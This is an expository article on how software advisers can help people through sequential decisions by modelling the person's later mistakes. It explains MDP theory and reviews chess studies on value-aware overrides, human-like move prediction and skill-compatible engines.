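# Assisting people in sequential decisions by modelling what they will do next

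## Why the best next action can be bad advice

Assistance in sequential decision making is the study of how an adviser, usually software, can help a person make a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. Chess players make such choices, as do doctors who adjust a treatment from week to week and programmers working through a large repair. A program could recommend the best available step in each case, but whether a step is good depends on what comes after it, which is usually up to the person. A line of play that wins for an expert can leave a beginner in a position they have no idea how to handle.

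Most researchers who work on the problem use tools from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning to act well over time. The usual textbook case has one agent that makes all its own decisions. When an adviser influences some of the decisions and a person makes the rest, the mathematics has to change in one small way, which can reverse the advice.

### States, policies and values

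The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. A *state* describes the situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board. An *action* is something the decision maker can do there. The model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a *reward* $R(s,a)$, a number that scores the step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This is nearly true of board positions but less true of people, because a tired or discouraged player will do worse from the same position. A modeller must either include the tiredness in the state or leave it out.

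A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *human policy*, written $\pi_H$, is the policy the assisted person follows without help. If $\pi_H(a \mid s) = 0.3$, this person takes action $a$ in state $s$ three times in ten. A *value function* gives the expected total reward from each state onward under some policy. A *Q-value* is the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy after that. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines both for any policy, so the same state can have a lower value under the human policy, $V^H$, than under the optimal policy, $V^*$.

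The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. In words, being here is worth the reward for the next step plus the worth of wherever that step leads. Under optimal play the next step is the best one:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later; at $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. For the person's own play, an average over the actions they tend to take replaces the maximum:

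$$V^H(s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^H(s') \Big]$$

The expressions in square brackets are the Q-values, $Q^*(s,a)$ in the upper equation and $Q^H(s,a)$ in the lower. Both start with the same action in the same state and use the same probabilities for what the action leads to. They differ in the *continuation*, meaning everything the person does after that action, which is optimal in $Q^*$ and follows the person's usual behaviour in $Q^H$. No continuation beats an optimal one, so $Q^H$ is never higher than $Q^*$, but the gap can vary a great deal between actions.

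*Naive advice* recommends the action with the highest $Q^*$. It is the obvious default wherever a strong program exists, and Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) use it as the baseline for their chess experiments in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They object that it assumes the person will act optimally afterwards.

### Two moves

Suppose a player must choose between two moves. Move A is worth 1 if the player then finds the right follow-up, and 0 if not. Move B is worth 0.7 whatever the player does next. If the player continues optimally, they are certain to find the follow-up, so $Q^*$ is 1 for A and 0.7 for B, and a naive assistant would recommend A.

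Now let $p$ be the probability that this player finds the follow-up. $Q^H$ is then $p$ for move A and still 0.7 for B, so B is the better recommendation whenever $p$ is below 0.7. A player who finds the follow-up half the time loses 0.2 on average by taking the naive advice.

Naive advice can also be worse than no advice. Take the same player, with $p = 0.5$, and suppose that without help they pick A and B equally often. Their expected result is half of 0.5 plus half of 0.7, or 0.6. An assistant that persuades them to choose A lowers it to 0.5, and one that persuades them to choose B raises it to 0.7. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action, here $Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s)$, is what the person gains by taking that action once and then acting as usual. The advantage of A is −0.1 and that of B is +0.1. If the estimates are right, advice that picks the highest $Q^H$ never has a negative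 advantage, because the largest of several numbers is never below their average. Murphy gives the general form of this guarantee, the policy improvement theorem. A policy that takes the action with the highest $Q^H$ in every state does at least as well as $\pi_H$ from every state.

That is a floor, and sometimes a low one. Let the assistant stay for the second move. If the player misses the follow-up, there is a chance $q$ that the assistant supplies it and the player plays it. Move A is now worth

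$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is $0.5 + 0.5q$, which exceeds 0.7 once $q$ exceeds 0.4. So for the same player in the same position, an assistant should recommend A if it will probably be there next turn, but not if it is about to leave. For a weaker player, with $p = 0.2$, $q$ must exceed 0.625. At $q = 1$, A is worth 1 whatever the player's skill. An assistant that chose the first move by $Q^H$ would still recommend B, which is worth only 0.7, even if it could supply the follow-up every time.

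The right advice depends on who makes the later decisions. It is a mistake to model a person as being on their own when they are not, or as an expert when they are not one.

The example also suggests when the extra modelling is worthwhile. The assistant's estimate of $p$ only has to be on the correct side of 0.7. If the true figure is 0.5 and the assistant guesses 0.2, the advice is still right. If the true figure is 0.8 and the assistant guesses 0.6, it recommends B and the player earns 0.1 less than with naive advice.

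### Cliffs, grids and pills

A standard exercise in reinforcement learning has the same structure. A walker crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. The walker is a program that sometimes moves at random to explore, so its later moves are imperfect by design.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the cliff to contrast two learning methods. Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ and settles on the route along the edge, where the walker keeps falling off as long as the random moves continue. SARSA estimates the value of the policy the walker is following, including its random moves, and settles on a longer route further from the drop. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that moving right above the cliff is optimal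 if subsequent actions are also optimal, and the same condition applies to advice.

The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives numbers on how many slips it takes to change the answer in a different small grid. The learner there can start by going up or right, and going up leads to a square where a random step is very dangerous.

| Later behaviour | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
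| Always optimal | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| 10% random moves | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| 20% random moves | 7.90 | 9.27 |

Going up has a clear advantage under optimal play. If one move in ten is random, that advantage falls to less than a point, and if one in five is random, going up becomes the worse choice. A learner that makes that many random moves is still far from bad at the task, since it takes its preferred action at least 80% of the time.

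Random slips are a crude model of human error, though, because human mistakes depend on the state. People take more care near real cliffs, and a chess player who is reliable in quiet positions may blunder in sharp ones. An assistant that assumed a constant error rate could overestimate or underestimate $Q^H$.

Medicine has long kept separate figures for perfect and typical use for this reason. CDC's *Contraceptive Effectiveness*, a table from the US public health agency, gives both figures for the percentage of women who become pregnant unintentionally in the first year of using each method. The pill has a lower rate than the copper intrauterine device with perfect use, at 0.3% against 0.6%, but a higher rate with typical use, at 9% against 0.8%. The pill depends on a decision every day and the device on almost none, much as move A needs a follow-up and move B does not.

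Newer figures weaken the contrast. WHO's *Oral contraceptives* (2025) reports that 4 to 7 women in 100 become pregnant in a year of typical use of the pill, and 1 in 100 with correct use. The figure for correct use would eliminate the pill's lead under perfect use, which was only a fraction of a percentage point, but the device still has a large lead under typical use. Typical use is also an average over many people. A woman who never misses a pill has a different $\pi_H$, so advice based on the average can be as wrong for her as advice that assumes perfect use is for someone who misses pills.

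### When naive advice is right

An action's shortfall is the gap between its $Q^*$ and $Q^H$, the amount the person will lose through later mistakes if they start with that action. Naive advice is correct if the person continues optimally, because every shortfall is then zero. This is trivially true of the last decision in a series, since no later decisions remain. Naive advice is also correct if the choice does not affect what skill is needed later, because the person then loses the same amount through later mistakes whichever action they take, and the ranking of actions does not change.

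When those conditions don't hold, naive advice is still correct as long as the difference in shortfalls is smaller than the lead. In the two-move example, A leads by 0.3 under optimal play. Its shortfall is $1 - p$, and B's is zero. The advice therefore fails when $1 - p$ is greater than 0.3, or equivalently when $p$ is below 0.7, the same threshold as before. This suggests that naive advice is most likely to fail when the options are close under optimal play and one of them demands much more of the person afterward. When one option leads by a wide margin, a model of the person will rarely change the recommendation.

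### Four things an assistant may need to know

An assistant that goes beyond naive advice needs information about the person, and "a model of the user" can mean several different things.

The best recommendation depends partly on how the person acts alone, which is $\pi_H$, or $p$ in the example, and partly on whether they follow advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) models these separately, giving the person a fixed, suboptimal policy and a level of adherence, and it also lets the machine say nothing. The separation is sensible because someone can be excellent at finding follow-ups but ignore recommendations, or follow a recommendation and then not know how to continue. Refusal is common enough to matter. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time.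 In the two-move example, $q$ already includes adherence. If the assistant always has the follow-up ready but the player accepts it only 30% of the time, then $q$ is 0.3, move A is worth 0.65, and B is the better recommendation.

The assistant may also need to know what the person wants, since real people's rewards are not stated in advance as they were in the example. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives the advised person two sets of unknowns, one for the reward they are pursuing and one for the biases in how they pursue it. A player who chooses B every time may be unable to find the follow-up to A, or may be able to find it easily but not want what A leads to. Their choices are identical in both cases, but only in the first would they benefit from being shown the follow-up.

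Rejected advice is similarly ambiguous. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects each proposed change to a piece of work. The chance of acceptance rises with the gain the user sees in the proposal and falls with a penalty for its distance from the current state, since bigger changes take more effort to check. A user might reject a sweeping rewrite that would improve a program because they have no time to inspect it, but accept a smaller patch. An assistant that treated every refusal as dislike would learn the wrong preferences. The evidence for the planner built on this model comes from simulated users, so the penalty is more a reasoned assumption about people than a measurement.

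$\pi_H$ is defined as the person's behaviour without assistance, but assistance may change that behaviour. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows how this can lead to worse decisions even when nobody behaves foolishly. In its model, a decision maker receives advice from an AI system, updates their beliefs, and then decides how much further checking is worthwhile. The advice can persuade them to check less without being accurate enough to replace the checks they skip, which makes the final decision worse. However, when the world has only two possible states, no AI signal lowers decision quality in this model for a broad class of checking costs. The result is theoretical, so it leaves open how often real advice causes this harm. The paper proposes finding out by recording follow-up tests, searches and verification alongside final choices.

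The two-move example shows why such records would matter. Suppose the player finds the follow-up with probability $p = 0.75$, which makes A narrowly the better move. If the player looks less carefully at the next position because a trusted program recommended A, and $p$ drops to 0.65, then B would have been the better recommendation. An assistant that had measured $p$ perfectly on games the player played alone would still have wrongly recommended A.

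## Chess moves chosen for the player who must continue the game

An assistant that ranks actions by $Q^H$ can get $\pi_H$ by assuming that people err in a particular way or by learning from records of what they did. Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, has co-written studies of both kinds. The earlier study assumed a bias and tested help on a small grid, and the later one learned human errors from chess games.

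### Bonuses on a grid

*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) considers two parties in one MDP. The agent takes all the actions, while the principal can only change the agent's behaviour, within a fixed budget. A website that awards badges is in roughly the principal's position.

The agent plans with a known bias. A short-sighted agent ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps. A present-biased agent gives too much weight to immediate rewards, like someone who prefers 10 dollars today to 11 tomorrow, but prefers 11 dollars on day 101 to 10 on day 100.

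The principal can change the rewards before the agent starts, at a cost equal to the size of each change, and the agent then plans with the new rewards. Or she can wait until the agent is about to act and offer a bonus for one particular action, which Yu and Ho call an action nudge. This costs her the difference between the Q-values the agent perceives for the action it prefers and the one she wants. An agent who thinks going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 3 needs a bonus of 2 before right looks as good as left.

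Yu and Ho prove that a principal who designs for a rational agent when the real one is short-sighted can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward she would have earned with the correct model. For example, a bonus five steps away has no effect on someone who looks only two steps ahead. The result is a worst case, so it does not show how large the loss usually is.

They also ran an experiment with 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers collected points by moving around a 10-by-10 grid and could see the rewards only of nearby squares. One group played on unaltered grids, another played on grids whose rewards an algorithm had changed to suit a short-sighted player, and the rest saw messages offering a bonus for moving in a certain direction. Changing the rewards raised the average total by 142.9 points at a cost of 73.7. The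 messages raised it by 119.2 at a cost of 50.3, so the net gain was about 69 points either way.

The experimenters caused the short-sightedness by hiding most of the grid, so they knew what the bias was. Even so, their model predicted only 53.8% of the moves on the unaltered grids, compared with 33.2% for a model of a rational player. A chess player's biases aren't known in advance, and chess players make many kinds of mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues, whose chess study appeared in April 2026, therefore dropped the assumed bias and trained a model on games that people had played. They also replaced bonuses with overrides, in which the assistant makes the move itself.

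### One override

The assistant in their framework has two parts. The *gating function* $\phi(s)$ is the probability that it overrides the person in state $s$. The *override policy* $\pi_I(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action when it does. Together with the person's own choices they produce a new policy:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \phi(s)\,\pi_I(a \mid s) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)$$

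With no limit on overrides, the best assistant would play the whole game itself. Narayanan and colleagues therefore set an *intervention budget* $B$, the largest share of decisions that the assistant may override on average. In a game with $T$ decisions, the assistant must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(s_t)\Big] \le B$$

A budget of 0.05 allows an average of two overrides in a game where the player makes 40 moves. Overrides are limited because constant interruption is tiring and takes the decisions away from the player.

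In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. So $V^H(s)$ is the average score this player would get from position $s$. The opponent counts as part of the environment, and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ account for their replies.

Now suppose that the assistant can override only once in a game. If it plays move $a$ in position $s$, the person makes every later decision, so the expected score is $Q^H(s,a)$ by definition. If the assistant does nothing and never uses its override, the expected score is $V^H(s)$. The gain from the override is

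$$\Delta^H(s,a) = Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s)$$

This is the advantage from the two-move example. Since $V^H(s)$ is the same for every move, the best override is the move with the highest $Q^H$. This holds however the person errs, as long as $\pi_H$ is correct and the override doesn't change the person's later behaviour.

### When to use it

An assistant can also use the gain to rank the moments when it might step in. If it knew in advance how the game would go without help, it would wait for the position with the largest gain and override the player's move there.

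During a live game, the system can't determine in advance when its override will help most. It might use the override on a small improvement and be unable to prevent a blunder ten moves later, or save it for a blunder that never comes. Mathematicians call this an *optimal stopping* problem. Someone selling a house has the same difficulty if each buyer wants an answer before the next one arrives.

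Let $g(s)$ be the largest gain available in the current position, and let $G(s)$ be the expected gain from holding one unused override and using it as well as possible. Then

$$G(s) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[G(s') \mid s, \pi_H\big] \Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next position in which the player has to move. Suppose the best override now would add 4 percentage points to the expected score. There is a 30% chance that the player's next position will offer a gain of 20 points, and otherwise no further chance will come. Waiting is worth 6 points, so the assistant should wait.

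Narayanan and colleagues identify the stopping problem but do not solve it. In their experiments with a single override, they take its timing as given and compare only the moves.

When to help may well matter more than which move to choose. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, had two chess programs of equal strength play each other while a far stronger one could choose a few of White's moves. White scored 0.51 on average without help. One strong move at a random moment raised this to only 0.512. When the helper waited until its move would improve the estimated result by at least 0.205, a single move raised the score to 0.656, more than five randomly timed moves achieved (0.585). The helper always chose its own best move, and the players were weakened versions of the engine Stockfish, so these results are weak evidence about which move suits a human. They do suggest that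 an assistant would gain almost nothing by stepping in at most positions in a game.

### Several overrides

As in the two-move example, $Q^H(s,a)$ can give the wrong value for a move if the assistant may step in again later. The correct value is the Q-value under the combined policy $\bar\pi$, but $\bar\pi$ depends on $\phi$ and $\pi_I$, which the assistant is trying to choose.

A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows where the single-override rule goes wrong. Write $J$ for the expected score from the start of the game, and let $a_t$ be the assistant's move at step $t$ if it overrides there. The total gain from any pattern of overrides is

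$$J(\bar\pi) - J(\pi_H) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\phi(s_t)\,\Delta^H(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

So it is correct to add up the gains $\Delta^H$, even with many overrides, but they should be averaged over the positions that *assisted* play reaches. Narayanan and colleagues average over the positions that unassisted play reaches. Their average includes each override's own gain but omits the benefit of steering the game towards positions where the next override would be worth more.

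This approximation makes the problem easy, because the assistant only has to compute the largest gain in each position and override the player when that gain exceeds a threshold, set just high enough to keep overrides within the budget. The approximation should be good when overrides are rare, since assisted games then look much like ordinary ones. It would be poor for engines that alternate moves with a weaker partner, because the person makes only half of the later moves.

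### A clone of the human player

All of this requires estimates of $\pi_H$ and $V^H$. Narayanan and colleagues get them by *behavioural cloning*, training a model on records of human decisions to predict what people do in each state. They follow the method of *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the Maia family of human-like chess programs. Handicapping a strong engine would take less work, but the Maia paper points out that there is no particular reason why a weakened engine should make mistakes where people do.

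They started from a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, and trained it further on 256 million positions from Lichess, a free chess site. The positions came from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and were spread evenly over ratings from 400 to 2800. A rating measures playing strength based on past results. On Lichess, a player rated 2500 is stronger than about 99.6% of the others. Each record contained a position, the move the player chose and the result of the game.

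The trained network has two outputs. One gives a probability for every move, which serves as $\pi_H$. The other gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which serve as $V^H$ because the network learned to predict them from games that people finished by themselves. To estimate $Q^H$ for a move, the assistant simulates the move and uses the network's value for the resulting position.

The player's rating is one of the inputs, so a single network can model both a beginner and an expert. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a million positions in which changing only the rating setting changes the prediction of Maia-2, a similar program, from a blunder at the lowest setting to the best move at higher ones. Yet the network represents threats and other chess concepts almost equally well at every setting. Retraining only its final layer raised the share of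 these positions in which it chose the best move at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore represents the threat and still predicts the mistake, whereas a real beginner may not have seen the threat. This difference does no harm as long as the predicted moves are right, but it is a reason for caution in positions unlike those in the training data.

Even the best clones often predict the wrong move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, Maia-3, picks the move a human played 57.1% of the time, against 55.9% for the previous best model and 51.6% for the original Maia models. No model could reach 100%, because players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position. To estimate $Q^H$, an assistant needs accurate move probabilities more than a correct first guess.

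Monroe and colleagues found that predictions improve substantially if the model is given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. People make plans, which a single position does not show. The clone that Narayanan and colleagues trained is given only the current position, because they used the space for earlier positions to enter the player's rating.

### Simulated games

To measure the effect of one override, Narayanan and colleagues drew 100,000 positions from human games at each of five ratings between 800 and 2400. They compared the move the human had played, the move Stockfish rated best, and the move with the highest $Q^H$ according to the clone, which they call Valuemax. Stockfish is among the strongest chess engines, so its move represents naive advice. After each move, the clone finished the game 64 times, playing both sides at the original player's rating.

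Valuemax did better than Stockfish at every rating. Its lead shrank from more than 2 percentage points at 800 to about 0.3 points at 2400. The theory predicts this because stronger players continue the game closer to optimally, which brings $Q^H$ closer to $Q^*$.

However, Valuemax was almost guaranteed to come out ahead, because the same clone picked the moves and played the games used to evaluate them. If the clone's value estimates had been exactly right about its own play, Valuemax would have won by definition. The simulation does show how large Valuemax's advantage is. It also tests whether the network's two outputs agree, since the value output picks the moves and the move output plays the games. But it can't reveal errors that both outputs share. If the clone blunders more often in sharp positions than people do, it will steer players away from those positions, and the simulated games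 will make this look like good advice.

Predicting single moves well also doesn't guarantee realistic games. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite players from their games against players outside the group, had the models play each other, and compared the results with 1,609 real games among the eight. The models only partly reproduced the real games. One way of modelling the players mainly made the distribution of wins, draws and losses more realistic, while another mainly made the choice of openings more realistic. Elite grandmasters are unusual players, but a simulated continuation of any game is a long chain of predicted moves, so small errors can add up.

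With repeated overrides, whether Valuemax or Stockfish does better depends on the budget. Narayanan and colleagues simulated full games from the starting position, 2,560 for each combination of rating, strategy and threshold. Valuemax beat Stockfish at budgets as high as 0.5 for players rated 800, but only up to about 0.05 for players rated 2400. With larger budgets, Stockfish was better at every rating.

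Stockfish must overtake Valuemax at some budget. At a budget of 1 the assistant makes every move, so the continuation that Stockfish assumes for its own side is close to what will happen, while Valuemax still chooses each move as if a fallible human would make the next one. For a 2400-rated player, modelling the human no longer gives an advantage once the assistant makes more than about one move in twenty. Narayanan and colleagues write that their method keeps its lead with interventions up to half of the time, but this holds only for the weakest players they simulated.

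They also looked at which positions the assistant chooses when it overrides about 5% of moves. At rating 800, positions with a weak enemy king were 18.6 percentage points more common among the overrides than among the other positions. At 1200 the difference was 7.4 points, and at 2400 it was too small to be among the ten largest differences. One explanation they offer is that weak players need help to finish an attack, while strong players can deliver checkmate alone. If so, the assistant often helps players who are already doing well but might fail to win.

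### Twenty players

The human experiment was smaller. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players through local chess clubs: seven rated 800 to 1600, six rated 1600 to 2000 and seven rated 2000 to 2400. Each played ten games under each of the three conditions, for a total of 600 games.

Each game began partway through, just after the human move, the Stockfish move or the Valuemax move. The participant played on with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move. The opponent was the clone, set to the rating of the position.

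A lead of 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points would be too small to detect in 600 games, and Narayanan and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands might be necessary. (For the 0.3-point lead at the top rating, a standard calculation gives several hundred thousand per condition.) They therefore selected 100 atypical positions, 20 at each rating, in which the model predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish and the player's usual choice by at least 20 points.

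Below a rating of 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives, by more than 35 points in the lowest group. Between 2000 and 2400, Valuemax and Stockfish showed no detectable difference, although the model had predicted a difference of at least 20 points there too.

The result for weaker players is the best evidence in the study, because the clone predicted an effect that then appeared when real people played the games. This does not necessarily mean that the clone underestimated the effect, though. The outer groups each played only 70 games per condition, so the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. The prediction was also a minimum, so the average predicted difference over the selected positions must have been 20 points or more. A true difference of 20 or 25 points could easily have produced the observed one.

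The same margin applies to strong players. A real lead of 10 points for Valuemax could have gone unnoticed among seven players, but a lead of well over 20 would probably have been noticeable, so the prediction was likely too high.

The most likely reason is that the clone plays worse than the strong players it imitates. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested programs of this type against people on Lichess. Without looking ahead, the programs were roughly even with players rated below 2100 but scored only 11% to 12.5% against players above 2400. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had already noted that imitation can predict human moves without matching the strength of experts. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that doesn't will miss things they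 see, so it would underestimate how well they can follow up Stockfish's move. This fits the finding that participants with higher ratings did much better after Stockfish's moves.

Searching ahead seems to help a program match strong players. When Zhang and colleagues let their program search, and search longer in positions where it predicted that a human would stop to think, it played at about the level of its 2500-rated opponents. Narayanan and colleagues did not add search to their clone, but they acknowledge that strong players are hard to model and that Valuemax may underperform for them.

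The selection of positions probably contributed as well. Choosing the positions with the largest predicted gap tends to favour those where the prediction is too high. This bias is worse at 2400, where the average lead is only 0.3 points. A predicted lead of 20 points is therefore more likely to come from an error in the clone there than at 800, where real differences are larger.

### Whose mistakes?

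In chess, the human value function $V^H$ averages over both the player's later moves and the opponent's replies, as predicted by the clone. A move can therefore have a high $Q^H$ because the player will find it easy to continue, or because the opponent is likely to fall into a trap. Stockfish assumes good play from both sides, so neither advantage raises its evaluation of a move.

The experiments do not separate the two effects. The opponent is the clone in both the simulations and the human study, where real people replaced only the assisted side. The assistant therefore always had an exact model of the opponent, which no assistant has in an ordinary game between two people. Part of its lead over Stockfish could come from that model.

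A further condition, in which the assistant chooses moves as if the opponent errs like a human but the player continues perfectly, would help separate the effects of modelling the opponent and modelling the player. If those moves did as well as Valuemax, the benefit would come from modelling the opponent, and the results would have little bearing on tasks with no opponent, such as adjusting a treatment. If they did clearly worse, the benefit would depend on modelling the player's own limits. Valuemax's lead shrinks at higher ratings, but this doesn't separate the two effects, because stronger players in the simulations also face stronger opponents.

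### Moves that nobody had to accept

Participants took over the game after the recommended move had been played, so they could not refuse it. Narayanan and colleagues say they wanted to compare outcomes assuming that people follow the recommendation. The gains would be smaller for an assistant that only suggests moves, because people would sometimes reject its suggestions.

Participants also came to each position fresh, as the clone does, so they had no plan to abandon. In a player's own game, an override may disrupt a plan they have been preparing for several moves. The clone's lack of memory did little harm in this design but could do more in ordinary use.

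The journal version, which Narayanan and colleagues presented in Montréal in August 2026, acknowledges most of these limits. It describes the experiment as a test of whether the predicted mechanism carries over to real players, and it calls for a larger trial with more naturally sampled positions. It also points out that an assistant that always steers players towards positions they can already handle may keep them from positions they would learn from, a drawback that win rates don't measure.

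The study supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem, but a useful one. For players below about 2000, it is often better to choose another move when a good model predicts that the engine's top move will be hard to follow up. Such positions are uncommon enough that one override at a random moment gains, on average, between a fraction of a point and 2.5 points. The value of the modelling therefore depends heavily on finding the right moments, a problem the study leaves open. Designers of other systems have instead assumed that the person will continue optimally. The tips for managers of a virtual kitchen, for instance, come from scoring actions by $Q^*$.

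## Strong chess engines that share a game with a weaker partner

Ranking moves by $Q^H$ suits an assistant that steps in rarely, but not an engine that plays about half the moves in a game. Its weaker partner may take over on the next move and may hand the game back on the move after. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) built chess engines for this situation and tested them in two team games. They call an engine *skill-compatible* if it does well alongside much weaker engines.

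### Two ways to share a game

In both games, two teams play chess against each other, and each team has a strong engine and a weak one. In *Stochastic Tag Team*, a coin toss before each move decides which of the team's engines makes it.

Let $\pi_H$ now stand for the weak partner's policy, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the team's expected score if it plays move $a$ in position $s$ and the coin goes on deciding who moves. If the strong engine plays as well as it can, the value of a position just before the toss is

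$$V(s) = \tfrac12 \max_a Q(s,a) + \tfrac12 \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

This is the combined policy $\bar\pi$ from the override framework, with the gating function $\phi$ fixed at one half. The strong engine cannot control when it moves, so it can only choose the move with the highest $Q$. Against the same opponents, that value lies between $Q^H$ and $Q^*$, inclusive, because the team's later moves mix strong and weak ones.

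In a tag-team version of the two-move example, the strong engine plays the follow-up to move A half the time, so A is worth $0.5 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the chance that the partner would find the follow-up. A is better than B if $p$ is above 0.4, whereas for a player who continues alone, $p$ must be above 0.7.

Longer plans are riskier. If a plan needs $k$ exact moves in a row, the team completes it with probability $(0.5+0.5p)^k$. For $k = 5$, this is about 24% if the partner finds each move half the time, and still only 77% if the partner finds each move nine times in ten.

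*Hand and Brain* is a chess variant that people also play. The strong engine is the brain and names a kind of piece, such as a knight. The weak engine is the hand and chooses a move with that kind of piece. The strong engine can therefore only narrow the weak engine's choice of moves, as another assistant does for people in a wildfire game.

If the hand keeps its usual relative preferences among the moves that remain, naming piece type $k$ is worth

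$$Q(s,k) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_k} \pi_H(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a \in A_k} \pi_H(a \mid s)}$$

where $A_k$ is the set of legal moves with that type of piece. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move worth 0.9, but the partner would find it only one time in five and would otherwise play a knight move worth 0.4. Naming the knight is worth 0.5. If every bishop move is worth 0.6, the brain should name the bishop.

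### Three agents

The benchmark was Leela, a strong open-source engine that chooses moves by *tree search*. Its neural network proposes likely moves in a position and estimates the chances of winning. The search tries the promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and repeats this, going deeper where the results are good. A move's score is an average over the lines explored after it. The calculation treats every later move by either side as one that a player like Leela would make.

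The *tree agent* keeps the search but runs it with Maia, the human-like engine. The search then mostly explores continuations that people tend to choose, so it gives little weight to a move that wins only through a follow-up few people would find. The agent still looks further ahead than Maia does alone, because Maia normally plays without search.

For each candidate move, the *look-ahead agent* considers who might make the next two moves. One coin toss decides who plays the opponents' reply and another decides who plays its own team's next move, which gives four equally likely cases. The agent predicts the moves in each case, estimates the team's winning chances in the resulting positions, and averages the estimates. This calculation is the tag-team equation cut off after those moves.

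Hamade and colleagues made the *attuned agent* by retraining a strong network on self-play games that included the weak partner. The network learns from the results of those games, so it gives a low value to a position that a perfect player would win but a team with the weak partner usually loses. The attuned agent can therefore allow for its partner without calculating what the partner will do.

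### Better partners, worse players

In the main experiments, both teams had the same weak engine, a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, so any difference in results came from the strong engines. The opposing team's strong engine was Leela. A win share of 50% would mean that the two teams were equally good.

| Strong engine | Win share in Tag Team | Win share in Hand and Brain |
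|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 55% to 56.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55% to 56.5% |
| Maia (control) | 7.5% | 27.5% |

(The paper's own tables disagree slightly on the Hand and Brain scores of the look-ahead and attuned agents, hence the ranges.)

All three agents beat Leela's teams in both games. In ordinary chess, where each engine plays alone, the same agents scored between 0.5% and 14% against Leela. Under the usual rating formula, a player is expected to score 66.5% against someone about 120 points weaker and 14% against someone about 315 points stronger. Choosing the strong partner by a tournament between the engines would have meant choosing Leela, which was the worst of the four for these teams.

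Similarity to the weak partner is not enough to make an agent a good teammate. In the control in the bottom row, Maia takes the strong engine's role. Maia resembles the weak partner far more closely than Leela does, yet its teams lost badly. They lost less badly in Hand and Brain, probably because a brain that names the wrong piece does less damage than a player who makes the wrong move. The successful agents gave up some playing strength but were still much stronger than Maia.

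The look-ahead agent's clear lead in Tag Team makes sense, since it is designed to calculate without knowing who moves next. Hand and Brain doesn't have this uncertainty because the weak engines make every move on both sides, so a search over human-like moves is close to the right model of the whole game. This may be why the tree agent did best there, though it led the other two by only a few points.

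### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

The opposing team also has a weak member, so a strong engine's lead could come from either side's mistakes, as with single overrides. Hamade and colleagues separated the two by looking at individual moves. They call it *helping* when the partner's mistakes become smaller and *tricking* when the opposing weak engine's mistakes become larger, and they use a third category for indirect effects.

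A version of the agent that only tricks had a win share of 62.5%, which is 12.5 points above an even score. A version that only helps had 57.0%, 7 points above even, and the full look-ahead agent was 16.5 points above even. The effects of tricking and helping partly overlap, and that of tricking is larger.

Only the benefit from helping the partner could carry over to tasks without an opponent, and it accounts for less than half of the lead. But helping works by itself, which is better evidence for modelling the partner than the combined figure.

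The benefit also depends on the engine's partner. When Hamade and colleagues used models of 23 individual players as partners, the median win share was 53.3%, a much smaller lead than in the best result with the standard partner. The approach failed with a weakened version of Stockfish, probably because such an engine's mistakes are not human-like. An agent that works well with one kind of weak partner can therefore be useless to another kind with the same rating.

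### What followed

Hamade and colleagues left testing with people to future work. Narayanan and colleagues later tested people, but only with single recommended moves.

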